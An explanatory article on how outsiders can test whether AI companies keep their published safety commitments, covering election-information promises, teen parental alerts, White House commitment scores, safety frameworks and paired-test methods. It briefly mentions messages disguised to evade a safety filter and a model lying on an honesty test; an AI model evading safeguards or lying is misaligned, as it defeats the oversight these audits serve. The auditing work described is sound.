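# Testing whether AI companies do what their safety commitments say

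## What AI companies promise and how outsiders can check

Companies that sell artificial intelligence (AI) products publicly state which requests a chatbot will refuse, how to recognise an AI-made image, how long they keep conversations and who may use which features. These statements are commitments, and many are voluntary. In an outside audit, people with no privileged access to the company, such as journalists, academics or civil society groups, run a planned test to compare what the product does with what the company wrote.

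Election information gave an early example of a gap between what AI companies promised and what they did. On 15 January 2024 OpenAI (2024) announced that ChatGPT would direct American users to the voting-information site CanIVote.org when they asked certain procedural questions, such as where to vote. A month later, Anthropic's *Preparing for global elections in 2024* (2024) promised that US users who asked the chatbot Claude for voting information would see a pop-up offering to take them to TurboVote, a nonpartisan resource. The pop-up was due "over the next few weeks".

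In March 2024 the investigative news site Proof News reported a test of both promises in *Leading AI Companies OpenAI and Anthropic Are Not Keeping Their Election Promises*. Its reporters put six voting questions to the free versions of four chatbots. ChatGPT never mentioned CanIVote.org, even in reply to "Where do I vote?", and Claude never mentioned TurboVote. Meta AI and Google's Gemini did what their makers had announced. Meta AI linked to a federal government page every time, and Gemini consistently suggested a Google search instead. An Anthropic spokesperson told Proof News that "a couple of bugs" had delayed the pop-up. OpenAI did not respond.

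The test was small, and neither company had named a start date. For Anthropic, "the next few weeks" had arguably not run out, so the finding is closer to a late feature than a broken promise. OpenAI's case is harder to excuse because two months had passed and the reporters used the company's own example.

Both products have changed since. In November 2024 OpenAI reported that roughly one million ChatGPT responses had directed people to CanIVote.org in the month before the US election. In October 2026 Schaul and Duncan observed that ChatGPT and Claude both add a link to a trusted partner site below many election answers (*We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, Washington Post, 2026). The reporters also collected more than 3,000 AI-generated voter guides and found serious errors, including a Missouri Senate race that did not exist. A company can keep its promise to supply a link and still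 give a wrong answer above it, so a tester has to decide early whether to test the promise or the quality of the answer.

### Four kinds of promise

Some commitments cover what a product will refuse to do. Google writes in its *Policy guidelines for the Gemini app* that Gemini "should not generate" material that encourages or enables dangerous activities. Its examples include instructions for self-harm and guides to building weapons. But Google describes these guidelines as something it aspires to, and concedes that Gemini may sometimes break them.

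Labelling commitments concern the origin of AI-made content. OpenAI says on a help page that supported images from its tools carry two signals: Content Credentials (C2PA), an industry standard for attaching signed information about origin to a file, and SynthID, an invisible watermark in the image itself. It adds that coverage varies by product, model, file type and how the user exports the image.

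Users can check only some of what companies promise about their data. When someone deletes a conversation with Claude, Anthropic promises to remove it from the chat history immediately and from its back-end storage within 30 days. Users can check their chat history, but nobody outside the company can inspect the storage. The same limit applies to OpenAI's promise, on its help page *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*, not to use temporary chats to improve its models while they remain temporary. OpenAI may still keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety purposes.

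Access controls determine who gets which version of a product. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (18 August 2026) commits the company to automatically placing users in a more protective version if they state an age between 13 and 17, or if its system estimates that they are under 18. A tester can check the first condition by stating an age. The second is harder to test because it depends on the system's estimate, not the user's actual age. OpenAI still keeps this commitment if its system mistakes a 16-year-old for an adult and gives them the adult version.

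Companies also publish rules for their users, which are easy to confuse with commitments. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, prohibit uses such as fraud and harassment. These rules bind the customer, and OpenAI promises little in them about how the product will respond. They also prohibit "unsolicited safety testing", which matters to anyone planning an audit.

### Model, product and API

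A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. Most people never use one on its own. They use consumer products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which are apps and websites where the company adds standing instructions, filters, web search and features such as pop-ups to a model. Software developers instead use an application programming interface (API), which lets their programs send text to the model and receive its output. The API may lack many of the additions. For its 2024 pop-up, Anthropic planned to use a classifier, a program that sorts messages into categories, to spot election questions, and a set of rules to trigger the redirect. This safeguard was outside the model, so a test through the API would have missed it.

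The reporters had run into this problem in an earlier test, which Proof News's *How We Tested Leading AI Models Performance on Election Queries* describes. In January 2024, Proof News convened more than 40 election officials and other experts. Its software sent the same questions to five models through APIs, and the experts worked in teams, whose majorities rated half of the 130 answers inaccurate. Meta and Google objected that their consumer chatbots would better reflect their work on voter information, and Anthropic explained that its safeguards would reach its chatbot first. The reporters tested the consumer products in March in response to those objections.

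Some answers improved. When testers asked GPT-4 through the API in January whether a voter could wear a MAGA hat to the polls in Texas, its answer was yes. In March, the chatbot versions of ChatGPT and Claude gave the more accurate answer that Texas law prohibits clothing promoting a candidate within 100 feet of a polling place. The improvement can't be credited to the interface alone, because the models and the date also changed. The January round used GPT-4 and Claude 2, and the March round used ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 3 Sonnet.

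### Why the same question gets different answers

A language model composes its reply step by step instead of retrieving a stored one. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next word or word fragment, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. A different pick early on can change the rest of the answer. Google warns Gemini's users about this in its guidelines, where it calls such models "probabilistic".

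One answer is therefore weak evidence, and a short run of good answers is weaker evidence than it seems. If tries are independent, a product that breaks its promise one time in ten has about a 53 per cent chance of passing six in a row (0.9 to the sixth power), but only a one-in-a-million chance of failing all six. By this calculation, the failures of ChatGPT and Claude in March 2024 are much stronger evidence than the clean records of Meta AI and Gemini, although six related questions asked on one occasion are not fully independent.

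Besides varying by chance, answers may depend on the user's location, account settings or earlier conversations. Hsu's New York Times article *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User* reports that academics studying this for election questions consider it too early for firm conclusions about systematic bias. Companies also change their products without notice. The civil society group States United was halfway through collecting data for *AI and Elections* (2026) when, around 2 February, Google's AI search feature began answering many election questions with only a list of links. Its written summaries had mentioned an official state election site 55.6 per cent of the time; the lists contained no such recommendation. Contact with a company can also affect the answers. Schaul and Duncan noticed that OpenAI and Amazon appeared to change how their chatbots handled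 requests for voter guides after the reporters got in touch.

### What counts as a refusal

A refusal is when the product declines to do what the user asked. The model may write the refusal because the company trained it to, or a separate filter may block the request or the finished answer. Many refusals are partial. The product may decline one part of the request and help with the rest, or point the user elsewhere, as Gemini did with voting questions in 2024.

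More refusals do not necessarily mean a safer product, since a chatbot that refused every request would comply with any list of forbidden topics but be useless. Anthropic accounted for this in the election tests reported in *An update on our election safeguards* (2026). It matched 300 harmful requests, such as attempts to produce election misinformation, with 300 legitimate ones, and counted a response as appropriate if the model refused a harmful request or fulfilled a legitimate one. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 100 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 99.8 per cent, which corresponds to one inappropriate response if each request ran once.

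### Paired tests and sock-puppet accounts

Outside testers work with a product's inputs and outputs. *Auditing Algorithms* (Metaxa, Park and colleagues, 2021) defines an algorithm audit as repeatedly querying an algorithm and observing its output to draw conclusions about its hidden workings and possible effects. The paper traces the method to audit studies in the social sciences.

In a paired test, two testers or accounts that differ in only one trait make the same request, and the researcher compares their treatment. The method draws heavily on fair-housing work in the United States, where organisations sent, for example, a Black and a white tester with matching incomes and family circumstances to ask the same agent about the same flat. Neither tester could have proved discrimination alone, because an agent can always say that the flat has just been taken. With an AI product, the pair might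 be two new accounts that differ only in the age their owners state. If the company has promised extra protection for teenagers, identical treatment is the warning sign, whereas in housing a difference in treatment is the sign of a violation. Because answers vary by chance, a single pair is weak evidence in either case.

A sock-puppet account is one that a researcher or a program runs as an invented user. Auditors of online platforms adopted the technique because search engines, shops and video sites adapt what they show to each visitor, and real visitors' long, untidy histories make it hard to isolate a cause. An invented user has only the history that the researcher gives it. In its 2026 study, States United compared an account that had a record of browsing election-sceptic material with a private browser session that had no such record. Changes to the platform can easily confound such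 a comparison. All 79 responses to the sceptic account were bare lists of links, but the group collected them all after Google had begun to change its format. The private session still produced some written summaries on some days in that period, so the account's history may have played a part, or Google may have been adjusting the rollout.

### Three ways of checking

The three ways to check a commitment are to test it from outside, to read what the company publishes, and to inspect the company with its consent. Each suits different questions.

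| Question | Reading publications | Testing from outside | Inspecting with consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did the company promise, and when? | Yes | No | Adds internal plans and launch dates |
| Does the chatbot link to the promised voting site? | Only the company's word | Yes, for the questions and dates in the test | Yes |
| How often does it do so across all users? | Only if the company publishes a rate | No, only an estimate for the test questions | Yes, if the company keeps suitable logs |
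| Does a deleted chat leave storage within 30 days? | Only the company's word | No | Yes |
| Why did a safeguard fail? | Only the company's explanation | Rarely | Often |

Testing starts with reading a company's current commitments, because they change. By 20 October 2026, according to OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), ChatGPT was drawing US voting information from the organisation Democracy Works and adding links to official election sources. A tester looking for CanIVote.org that month would have been checking a promise from an earlier election. Reading can also be a study in itself, as when researchers scored companies on their voluntary commitments to the White House. But published figures often lack a number that readers need to interpret them. OpenAI reported one million responses in 2024 without giving the total number of voting questions, so readers can't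 tell whether that was nearly all of them or a small fraction.

Outsiders can also measure rates themselves, within limits. In January and February 2026, before the Democracy Works arrangement began, States United found that ChatGPT mentioned a state election site in 88.2 per cent of its answers about polling places, but in only 33.6 per cent of its answers to other voter questions. Those percentages describe a fixed set of questions, mostly about three states, over a few weeks, and they do not explain why ChatGPT behaved as it did. The same problem arose when a user found no Content Credentials on images from ChatGPT and asked about it in Hamza_Javed's thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *C2PA not working on ChatGPT Images*. The reply listed as possible causes a gradual rollout, the way the user had downloaded the files, or the loss of the data somewhere along the way, all of which look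 the same from outside.

Inspection could tell them apart, because an inspector can read logs, storage records and source code and question the engineers. It is also the only real way to check promises about deletion and training data. But it requires the company's permission. The company can choose the inspector, limit which systems the inspector sees and ask to review the findings before publication, so how much an inspection report reveals depends on the terms of access. Outside testers don't need permission. If Proof News had needed it in March 2024, the two companies that it found had not kept their promises could have refused.

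## Turning a commitment into a claim that a test can refute

Proof News could test OpenAI's election promise with a single question because OpenAI had named the website and a question that should lead to it. Few commitments are that specific. When OpenAI announced ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026, it told parents who link their account to their child's that they can "receive safety notifications in limited high-risk situations". Many parents would expect an alert whenever their child mentions self-harm, which is more than OpenAI promised. A tester first has to rewrite the sentence as a testable claim, meaning one that a stated observation would show to be false.

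The rewriting has five steps:

1. Archive the dated text.
2. Identify who is making the promise, and for which product, users and places.
3. Separate the duty from hedges such as "may" or "in limited situations".
4. State what would count as a breach.
5. Record the exceptions.

### Working through one promise

Companies edit their help pages, and a page may show only a relative date such as "Updated: 2 days ago", so testers need their own dated copies. On 1 August 2026, OpenAI's *Parental controls in ChatGPT* mentioned no delay between linking two accounts and the first possible alert. By 28 October, OpenAI had renamed the page *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* and added a warning that alerts might not start for "up to a few hours" after linking. The default for using a teenager's conversations to improve OpenAI's models had also changed from off to on.

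The new warning bears on a dispute about whether the alerts work. In the *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* of 7 October, testers from the Youth AI Safety Institute, an arm of the advocacy group Common Sense Media, reported receiving no alerts from more than a dozen newly linked accounts. *Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026) reports OpenAI's objection that much of the alert testing took place before the accounts had finished linking. In ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026), OpenAI said only that most of the testing "may have" ended too early. If OpenAI had already published the warning when testing began, the testers missed a stated condition. If it added the warning later, they followed the text as it stood, although the accounts may still not have been ready. The August and October copies don't show whether the warning was there when testing began,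 but a copy from the first day of testing would have.

OpenAI made a firmer promise in an older text, *Introducing parental controls* (2025), which said that if the company's reviewers saw signs of acute distress, "we will contact parents", unless the parents had opted out. By 1 December 2026, OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* said that ChatGPT "may notify" them. Over the same period OpenAI extended the alerts to disordered eating and some cases of violence, so the promise became weaker but covered more situations. A tester has to choose one version and name it in the results.

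The second step is to define the scope. OpenAI makes this promise for ChatGPT accounts that a parent and a teenager have linked, so results from an unlinked account or the API neither support nor refute it. Alerts about disordered eating cover only conversations in Chat, not those in Work or Codex, two other parts of ChatGPT. OpenAI does not limit the alerts to particular countries, but some other settings vary by region, so the tester should state where the accounts were.

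The duty in the sentence is to notify the parent, hedged by "may" and "in limited situations". OpenAI adds that the alerts may not identify every concern. It also alerts a parent about self-harm or disordered eating only after specially trained human reviewers have identified a serious concern.

A loose reading drops all of this and reduces the commitment to "ChatGPT tells parents when their child talks about self-harm". One conversation without an alert would then break the promise. That would be unfair to OpenAI, since a reviewer may have read the conversation and reasonably decided that it was not serious, and the company had warned that it would miss some cases. An entirely literal reading is no use either, because "may notify" would hold even if no parent ever received an alert. A fair reading allows for borderline cases and occasional misses, and limits the test to the clear cases in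 which a parent would most rely on the feature. The 2025 text defines a clear case as one with signs of acute distress.

The tester can now write down the claim before starting:

> OpenAI alerts the parent within 24 hours in at least nine out of ten Chat conversations that two clinicians have independently judged to show acute distress. This applies when the parent is in the United States, has left notifications on, and linked their account at least 48 hours earlier to the ChatGPT account of a user registered as 15.

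A lower rate would count as a breach. The tester chose these numbers and should justify them. Forty-eight hours is well beyond the "few hours" that linking may take. Twenty-four hours is a generous limit for an urgent warning, but OpenAI has set no deadline. In August, Torney and Radesky's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* listed both the delay and the frequency of missed alerts among the things outsiders did not know. Since the claim is stricter than OpenAI's sentence, the tester should publish the two side by side, so that OpenAI can dispute the wording of the claim without disputing the observations.

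The last step is to record the exceptions. A parent can opt out of alerts and a teenager can unlink the accounts at any time, either of which stops the alerts. For violence, OpenAI alerts parents when it bans the teenager's account. An update of 13 July 2026 to OpenAI's *Vi presenterar föräldrainställningar* (2025), the Swedish edition of the announcement, excludes fictional writing, gaming, discussion of news and politics, general anger and abstract questions. A tester could therefore use a violent short story to check for false alarms, but not to check whether OpenAI sends the alerts it promised.

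### Outcomes, effort and process

The notification promise combines three kinds of commitment. The promise that a parent will receive an alert is about an outcome, which an outsider can observe. OpenAI's 2025 statement that it would keep improving its guardrails is a promise about effort, and a missed alert does not refute it, because a company can try hard and still fail. The promise that trained reviewers will assess each serious concern is about internal process. A tester who receives no alert can't tell whether the software missed the conversation, a reviewer dismissed it, or no reviewer saw it.

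The way a tester produces a failure also affects which claim it refutes. OpenAI conceded in 2025 that its guardrails "can be bypassed if someone is intentionally trying to get around them". If a tester writes as a distressed teenager might and no alert arrives, that is evidence against the claim that the feature works in ordinary use. If the tester instead disguises the message to evade detection, a missed alert refutes only the claim that the feature resists evasion, which OpenAI never made. If a company does advertise resistance to attack, that claim needs a separate test. The boundary is not always clear, since teenagers use slang and hints without trying to evade anything, so test messages should reflect how they write.

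Some apparent bypasses are part of the design. Common Sense Media counted it as a failure that teenagers could leave study mode during the Study Hours their parents had set. OpenAI told Fried that this was intentional, and its August announcement had described study mode during those hours as "on by default", which does not promise that teenagers can't turn it off.

### Scoring the White House commitments

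The largest published attempt to turn AI commitments into testable claims covers eight promises that companies made to the White House. Fifteen companies signed in 2023 and Apple followed in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divides the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the commitments. For example, the promise to encourage outsiders to report vulnerabilities became two questions: whether the company offers bounties, contests or prizes, and whether its existing bug bounty programme, which pays people for reporting flaws, covers its AI systems.

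Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, using what the companies had published by 31 December 2024. They agreed on 363, or 75.6 per cent, and the whole team discussed the rest. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to ambiguous wording, which is a good reason to have more than one person turn a commitment into a testable claim.

The average company scored 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent and Apple last with 13 per cent.

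| Commitment | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Watermarking and provenance | 4 | 92% |
| Public reporting | 7 | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | 4 | 55% |
| Information sharing | 4 | 53% |
| Red-teaming (simulated attacks and misuse) | 3 | 35% |
| Addressing society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |
| Third-party reporting of vulnerabilities | 2 | 34% |
| Security of model weights | 3 | 23% |

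Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and a thief who copies them can run the model. The paper's summary gives the average score for weight security as 17 per cent instead of 23. The difference comes from Palantir, which is listed at 0 per cent on this commitment in the text but at 100 in the detailed scores.

All of these scores measure disclosure. A company earned a point only if the researchers found documents showing that it had done what the indicator described. But apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies had never promised to publish evidence. A company could protect its weights well, keep quiet about it for security reasons and score zero.

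High scores can also be misleading. Companies that make no image or audio generators passed the watermarking indicators automatically. The eight that do make them averaged 83.9 per cent, but Wang and colleagues scored them by reading documents rather than by checking whether images carried a label. They also excluded journalism and outside analysis, so a finding like that of Proof News could not have lowered OpenAI's score.

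The bug bounties show how much a company's result can depend on how a test interprets the commitment. A year after the first companies signed, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* reported that the independent researcher Zach Stein-Perlman faulted OpenAI because its bounty programme excluded problems with its models. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI full marks on both bounty indicators for the end of that year. OpenAI may have changed its programme in between, or the indicators may have been easier to satisfy than Stein-Perlman's reading of the commitment. He himself thought the commitment was so vague that a bounty excluding many problems with models arguably complied.

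### When the wording decides the verdict

Vague wording also made it hard to say whether Google in February 2026 broke a promise in its Frontier Safety Framework. Companies use safety frameworks to explain how they will handle the most severe risks, such as help with biological weapons or loss of control over an AI system. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher sets out the case against Google on behalf of the Midas Project, a group that tracks violations of such policies.

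On 12 February Google released an update to Deep Think, a reasoning mode of Gemini 3. The updated version scored 84.6 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework requires evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". The Midas Project asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations. A Google spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied, and later added that Google had carried out further safety evaluations before launch. Seven days after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro and published a separate model card (a document describing a model and its safety tests) for it. Gallagher takes this as a sign that the updated Deep Think had already been running on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

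Whether Google broke its promise depends on how one reads it. If Google promised only to run evaluations, it may have done so, though outsiders can't check. If it also promised to publish the results at launch, it failed to do so for a week, but the words Gallagher quotes do not mention publication. If a new mode on an old model does not count as an update, no duty arose. This reading is the hardest to accept, because the framework refers to performance and the score more than doubled. But some of the gap may come from comparing a reasoning mode with a standard model, and the previous version of Deep Think would be a better comparison. The evidence supports a complaint that Google was slow and unclear, but does not establish that it skipped the evaluations.

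Such arguments can continue even when a commitment sets a numerical threshold. In August 2025 xAI published a rule against deploying any model that lies more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. According to Gallagher, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1 a week later with a score of 71.9 per cent, and said the threshold did not apply to a model designed for coding. Because a company can dispute a threshold's scope in this way, the procedure above settles scope before defining a breach.

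Many frameworks leave companies even more discretion. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored 12 frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 per cent, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34 per cent. These scores measure what the companies committed to on paper, not what they did. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions, including whether to pause development.

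Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened their commitments over time without a clear justification. A prominent later case was Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its commitment to pause development if it could not meet its own safety thresholds. Holden Karnofsky, who had helped design the original policy, said that it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". By that account, a strict promise can distort the measurements that would trigger it. Whether a company breached a commitment depends on the version in force at the time, and an audit should report withdrawn promises separately from broken ones.

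### What only an inspector can check

Several commitments in these frameworks cover things that never reach a public product. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) singles out internal use of models, information security and how companies make safety decisions. A model can cause harm before its release, for example if employees already use it for their work, and no test of a chatbot would detect this. Outsiders also usually can't tell under what conditions a company ran its own evaluations, or whether it softened a bad result.

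One remedy is a compliance review, in which an independent party checks whether a company follows its own framework. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, point out that staff may tell such a reviewer things they have not told their managers. They distinguish this from an adequacy review, which assesses whether the framework is good enough to control the risks. A company can pass a compliance review even if its framework is too undemanding to pass an adequacy review.

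How much to tell the public is a separate choice. Homewood and colleagues consider options ranging from complete silence to a detailed report. In their minimal version, the company only acknowledges that a review took place. Secrecy has some justification, because a reviewer's notes could help an attacker. But outsiders can't learn from an acknowledgment alone whether the company complied.

In late 2026 two companies went further and let evaluators work inside them. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six staff of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had received access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR,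 Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each with an agreed scope. These evaluators publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Readers of their reports should look for the agreed scope and any mention of redactions.

### When a commitment binds

A voluntary promise can have legal force once a company makes it to consumers. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive commercial practices. Under a 1983 policy statement by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably and it matters to their decisions. The FTC does not have to show that the company meant to deceive. This standard is close to the fair reading of the notification promise, because both depend on how a sensible parent would understand it. Private testers can't sue under the Act, but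 they can give their evidence to the FTC.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a safety framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. Stelling and colleagues note that it is still legally unclear what counts as a violation, so a court hearing a dispute like the one over Deep Think might have to settle the same questions of wording. Companies also choose which document they are legally bound to follow. According to Gallagher, shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate, less detailed framework to comply with the law and kept its fuller policy voluntary. State laws like this one may not last, since the White House recommended in March 2026 that Congress override them.

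The EU's AI Act imposes duties on providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks. Providers can sign a voluntary code of practice as a way to demonstrate compliance, and those that sign must give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria. The duties have applied since August 2025, and the Act set 2 August 2026 as the date from which the European Commission could enforce them with fines. OpenAI's promise to notify parents appears in a product announcement and on a help page, not in a safety framework, so a complaint about missing alerts would fit better under consumer law than under SB 53 or the code.

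## Choosing a test design and keeping it blind

In a paired test of extra protection for teenagers, the tester needs reason to think that age explains any difference between the answers the two accounts receive. Housing researchers have made similar comparisons since the 1950s, and both their methods and the objections to them apply to AI products.

### How a housing test runs

*What Have We Learned From Paired Testing in Housing Markets?* (Oh and Yinger, 2015) describes how organisers test for housing discrimination. They look for testers who could pass for typical home-seekers and train them all in the same script, in which they ask about an advertised home, then about similar ones, and express no other preferences. For each test, the organisers draw a home at random from current advertisements. They then match two testers, for example one Black and one white, and give both an invented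 income and household that would qualify them for that home. The two testers contact the agent separately, a short time apart and usually in random order. Afterwards, each fills in a report without talking to the other. An independent third party then compares the two reports (Ross, 2002, *Paired Testing and the 2000 Housing Discrimination Survey*).

The US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) sponsored four national studies of this kind between 1977 and 2012. *Housing Discrimination Against Racial and Ethnic Minorities 2012* (Turner, Santos and colleagues, 2013) reports on the largest, which had more than 8,000 tests in 28 metropolitan areas. In each test, a white tester and a Black, Hispanic or Asian tester, matched on gender and age, asked about the same recently advertised home. Both presented themselves as clearly able to afford it.

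White renters received better treatment than their Black partners in 28.4 per cent of the tests, and Black renters received better treatment in 19.6 per cent. The first figure, the gross measure, tends to overstate discrimination because some differences in treatment arise by chance. For example, the white tester may have visited first, and someone else may have taken the flat before the Black tester arrived. Subtracting the second figure from the first gives a net measure of 8.8 percentage points, which Turner and colleagues consider a conservative estimate. The net measure subtracts too much if some agents systematically favour Black renters, for instance in mostly Black neighbourhoods.

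Ross describes a "sandwich test", which adds a second white tester to the pair to measure directly how often treatment differs by chance. Race can't explain a difference between the two white testers, so the researcher takes the share of tests in which a white tester fares better than the minority tester and subtracts the share in which one white tester fares better than the other.

The 2012 study also checked whether agents could tell the testers' race. Three coders judged each tester's race from a name and voice recording, and three others also saw a photograph. Agents were more likely to refuse an appointment to Black and Asian renters whose race was obvious from name and speech than to those the coders took for white. A study in which agents often misread the testers' race would therefore find less discrimination than one in which they recognised it.

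Even well-run paired tests can miss discrimination. The HUD testers stopped after the first inquiry and visit, so the study could not detect discrimination in leases or mortgages. Ross points out that paired tests also miss rules that apply to everyone but harm one group more. For example, if a chatbot's filter blocked every message containing a certain slang word, a teenager's account and an adult's would get the same refusal in a paired test, even if only teenagers used the word.

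### Unseen differences between testers

Researchers can never match two people exactly, and the economist James Heckman based an influential objection on this fact. *Detecting Discrimination* (Heckman 1998) considers an employer who offers an applicant the job if X₁ + X₂ reaches a cutoff. The researchers have matched the testers on the qualities in X₁ but not on those in X₂, such as confidence in an interview. If the white testers have a higher average X₂, the researchers will mistake that advantage for discrimination.

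The problem remains even if X₂ has the same average in both groups, because it may vary more in one group than in the other. In Heckman's example, X₂ follows a bell curve with an average of zero in both groups, but its variance is 1 among white applicants and 2.25 among Black applicants. The table shows the hiring rates for testers with weak matched qualifications (X₁ = −1) and strong ones (X₁ = 1). The cutoff for white applicants is 0.

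| Matched qualifications | White applicants | Black applicants, same cutoff | Black applicants, higher cutoff (0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 15.9% | 25.2% | 20.2% |
| Strong | 84.1% | 74.8% | 69.1% |

With strong testers and the same cutoff for everyone, the study would find a gap of about nine points in favour of white applicants, although the employer does not discriminate. Strong candidates fail only if their X₂ is unusually bad, which is more common among Black applicants because their X₂ varies more in this example. Unusually good values are also more common among them, and weak candidates need one to succeed. So with weak testers, Black testers still get more offers when the employer discriminates by setting a higher cutoff for Black applicants. Heckman concludes that audits can find discrimination where none exists and hide it where it does.

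The job-market audits that Heckman reviewed suggest that such differences matter. In Denver, one pair completed 18 tests, with five in which only the white tester got the job and none in which only the Black tester did. Another pair completed 53 tests, with ten in which only the Black tester got the job and none in which only the white tester did. Chance is unlikely to explain this reversal, so the individual testers, or the employers they visited, probably made a difference.

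Defenders of housing tests reply that renting a flat is simpler than hiring someone, and that agents ask about so few traits that researchers can match testers on nearly all the ones that matter. Oh and Yinger add that the 2000 HUD study recorded some testers' real incomes and education, and that adjusting for these hardly changed the results. Other traits could still matter, and Yinger is a party to this dispute, having argued against Heckman's side in 1993. But Ross reaches a similar view, that the evidence is mixed for employment tests and does not show that differences between testers affected their treatment in housing tests.

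Another reply is to do without human testers. In a correspondence audit, researchers send written applications or emails and randomly choose the name on each, so the same text can come from either group. This removes differences in manner, but an employer may still assume that unseen qualities vary more in one group. Neumark (2012) proposed a statistical correction for this, which requires applications with different levels of qualifications. If unseen qualities vary more in one group, a better qualification should change that group's success rate less. The correction uses this pattern to separate the effect of unequal variation from discrimination, assuming that some qualifications are worth the same in both groups.

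Neumark and Rich (2019), in *Do Field Experiments on Labor and Housing Markets Overstate Discrimination?*, applied the correction to the ten earlier studies with suitable data. The findings of discrimination held up in the four housing studies. In the six job-market studies, just over half of the estimates fell to near zero, lost statistical significance or changed sign. Heckman's objection is therefore serious, but much less so where the decision is simple and the researcher controls nearly everything the party being tested sees.

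### What changes when the testers are accounts

Software testers come closer to that ideal because they don't differ in accent or mood, as human testers can. Two accounts can send the same words, and the researcher can toss a coin to decide which one is presented as a 15-year-old's.

A safety filter may score each message and act only on those above a threshold. Suppose a company blocks messages that score above 0.5 for teenagers and above 0.8 for adults. A tester who sends only blatant messages, scoring 0.95, or only mild ones, scoring 0.2, will get the same result for both ages and would wrongly conclude that the company treats them alike. Testers can avoid this mistake by writing messages at several levels of severity and reporting the results for each level.

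Using accounts also creates problems. Some chatbots have a memory feature that carries details from one conversation into the next. Two accounts that start out alike can also diverge, because an early difference in the answers changes what each user does next.

Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, tackled this on the social network X. They wrote 14 personas, each a detailed description of an invented user, and opened 80 accounts for each persona, 1,120 in all. A language model read every post an account received and chose how to react as that persona would. The researchers randomly divided each persona's accounts into a baseline group and three groups in which one visible trait differed: age, gender or location. They wanted to estimate:

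> Δ = E[Y | s₁, π] − E[Y | s₀, π]

Here Y is the outcome, such as the share of toxic posts in an account's feed, and E means its average. The trait X can see is s, such as a stated age of 55 (s₁) or 25 (s₀), and π is the persona's behaviour, which is the same in both cases. Comparing a real 55-year-old with a real 25-year-old would change both s and π, so the researcher could not tell whether X was responding to age or to behaviour.

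Averaged over all personas, changing a trait made little difference. But within single personas, statistically significant effects appeared about twice as often as chance would predict, and they ran in different directions. An auditor of a chatbot should therefore test several kinds of teenager, since an average could hide that a safeguard works for some and fails for others. Morosini and colleagues argue that any bias in the language model cancels out because it affects both sides of the comparison. That keeps the bias from distorting the comparison between accounts, but it does not show that real people would behave as the personas did.

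Testers also need to take care with the location and device an account appears to use. For *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026), researchers gave their accounts US IP addresses, language settings and time zones, and checked that the browser did not reveal a different location. A mismatch could have changed what TikTok showed or made the accounts look unusual.

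Staged rollouts are harder to control for, because companies often release a feature to a fraction of accounts first and outsiders seldom know which ones. If the teenager's account has the new feature and the adult's does not, a tester with only that pair can't tell whether a difference comes from age or from the rollout. If testers use many pairs and randomly assign which account in each is the teenager's, the feature should appear about equally often in both groups.

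### Which design suits which promise

Running invented users is one of several ways to test a product. Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues described five test designs in *Auditing Algorithms: Research Methods for Detecting Discrimination on Internet Platforms* (2014). The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, added a sixth, testing through APIs, in *Technical methods for regulatory inspection of algorithmic systems in social media platforms* (2021). The table matches the six designs to AI companies' promises.

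| Design | What the tester does | Promises it suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code audit | Reads the company's code and documents | Deletion of data, internal review | Needs the company's consent or a legal order |
| User survey | Asks real users what happened, or collects records they agree to share | Features that should reach ordinary users, such as alerts to parents | Memories are unreliable, and users differ in many ways at once |
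| Scraping audit | Collects web pages automatically | Labels on public AI-made content | Finds patterns but not their causes |
| API audit | Sends requests through the API | Refusals by the model itself | Can miss safeguards in the consumer product |
| Sock-puppet audit | Runs accounts for invented users | Protections that depend on age, place or subscription | Invented users may not behave like real ones |
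| Crowdsourced audit | Asks many people to carry out set tasks | Promises that should hold across regions and devices | Costs more and gives less control over account histories |

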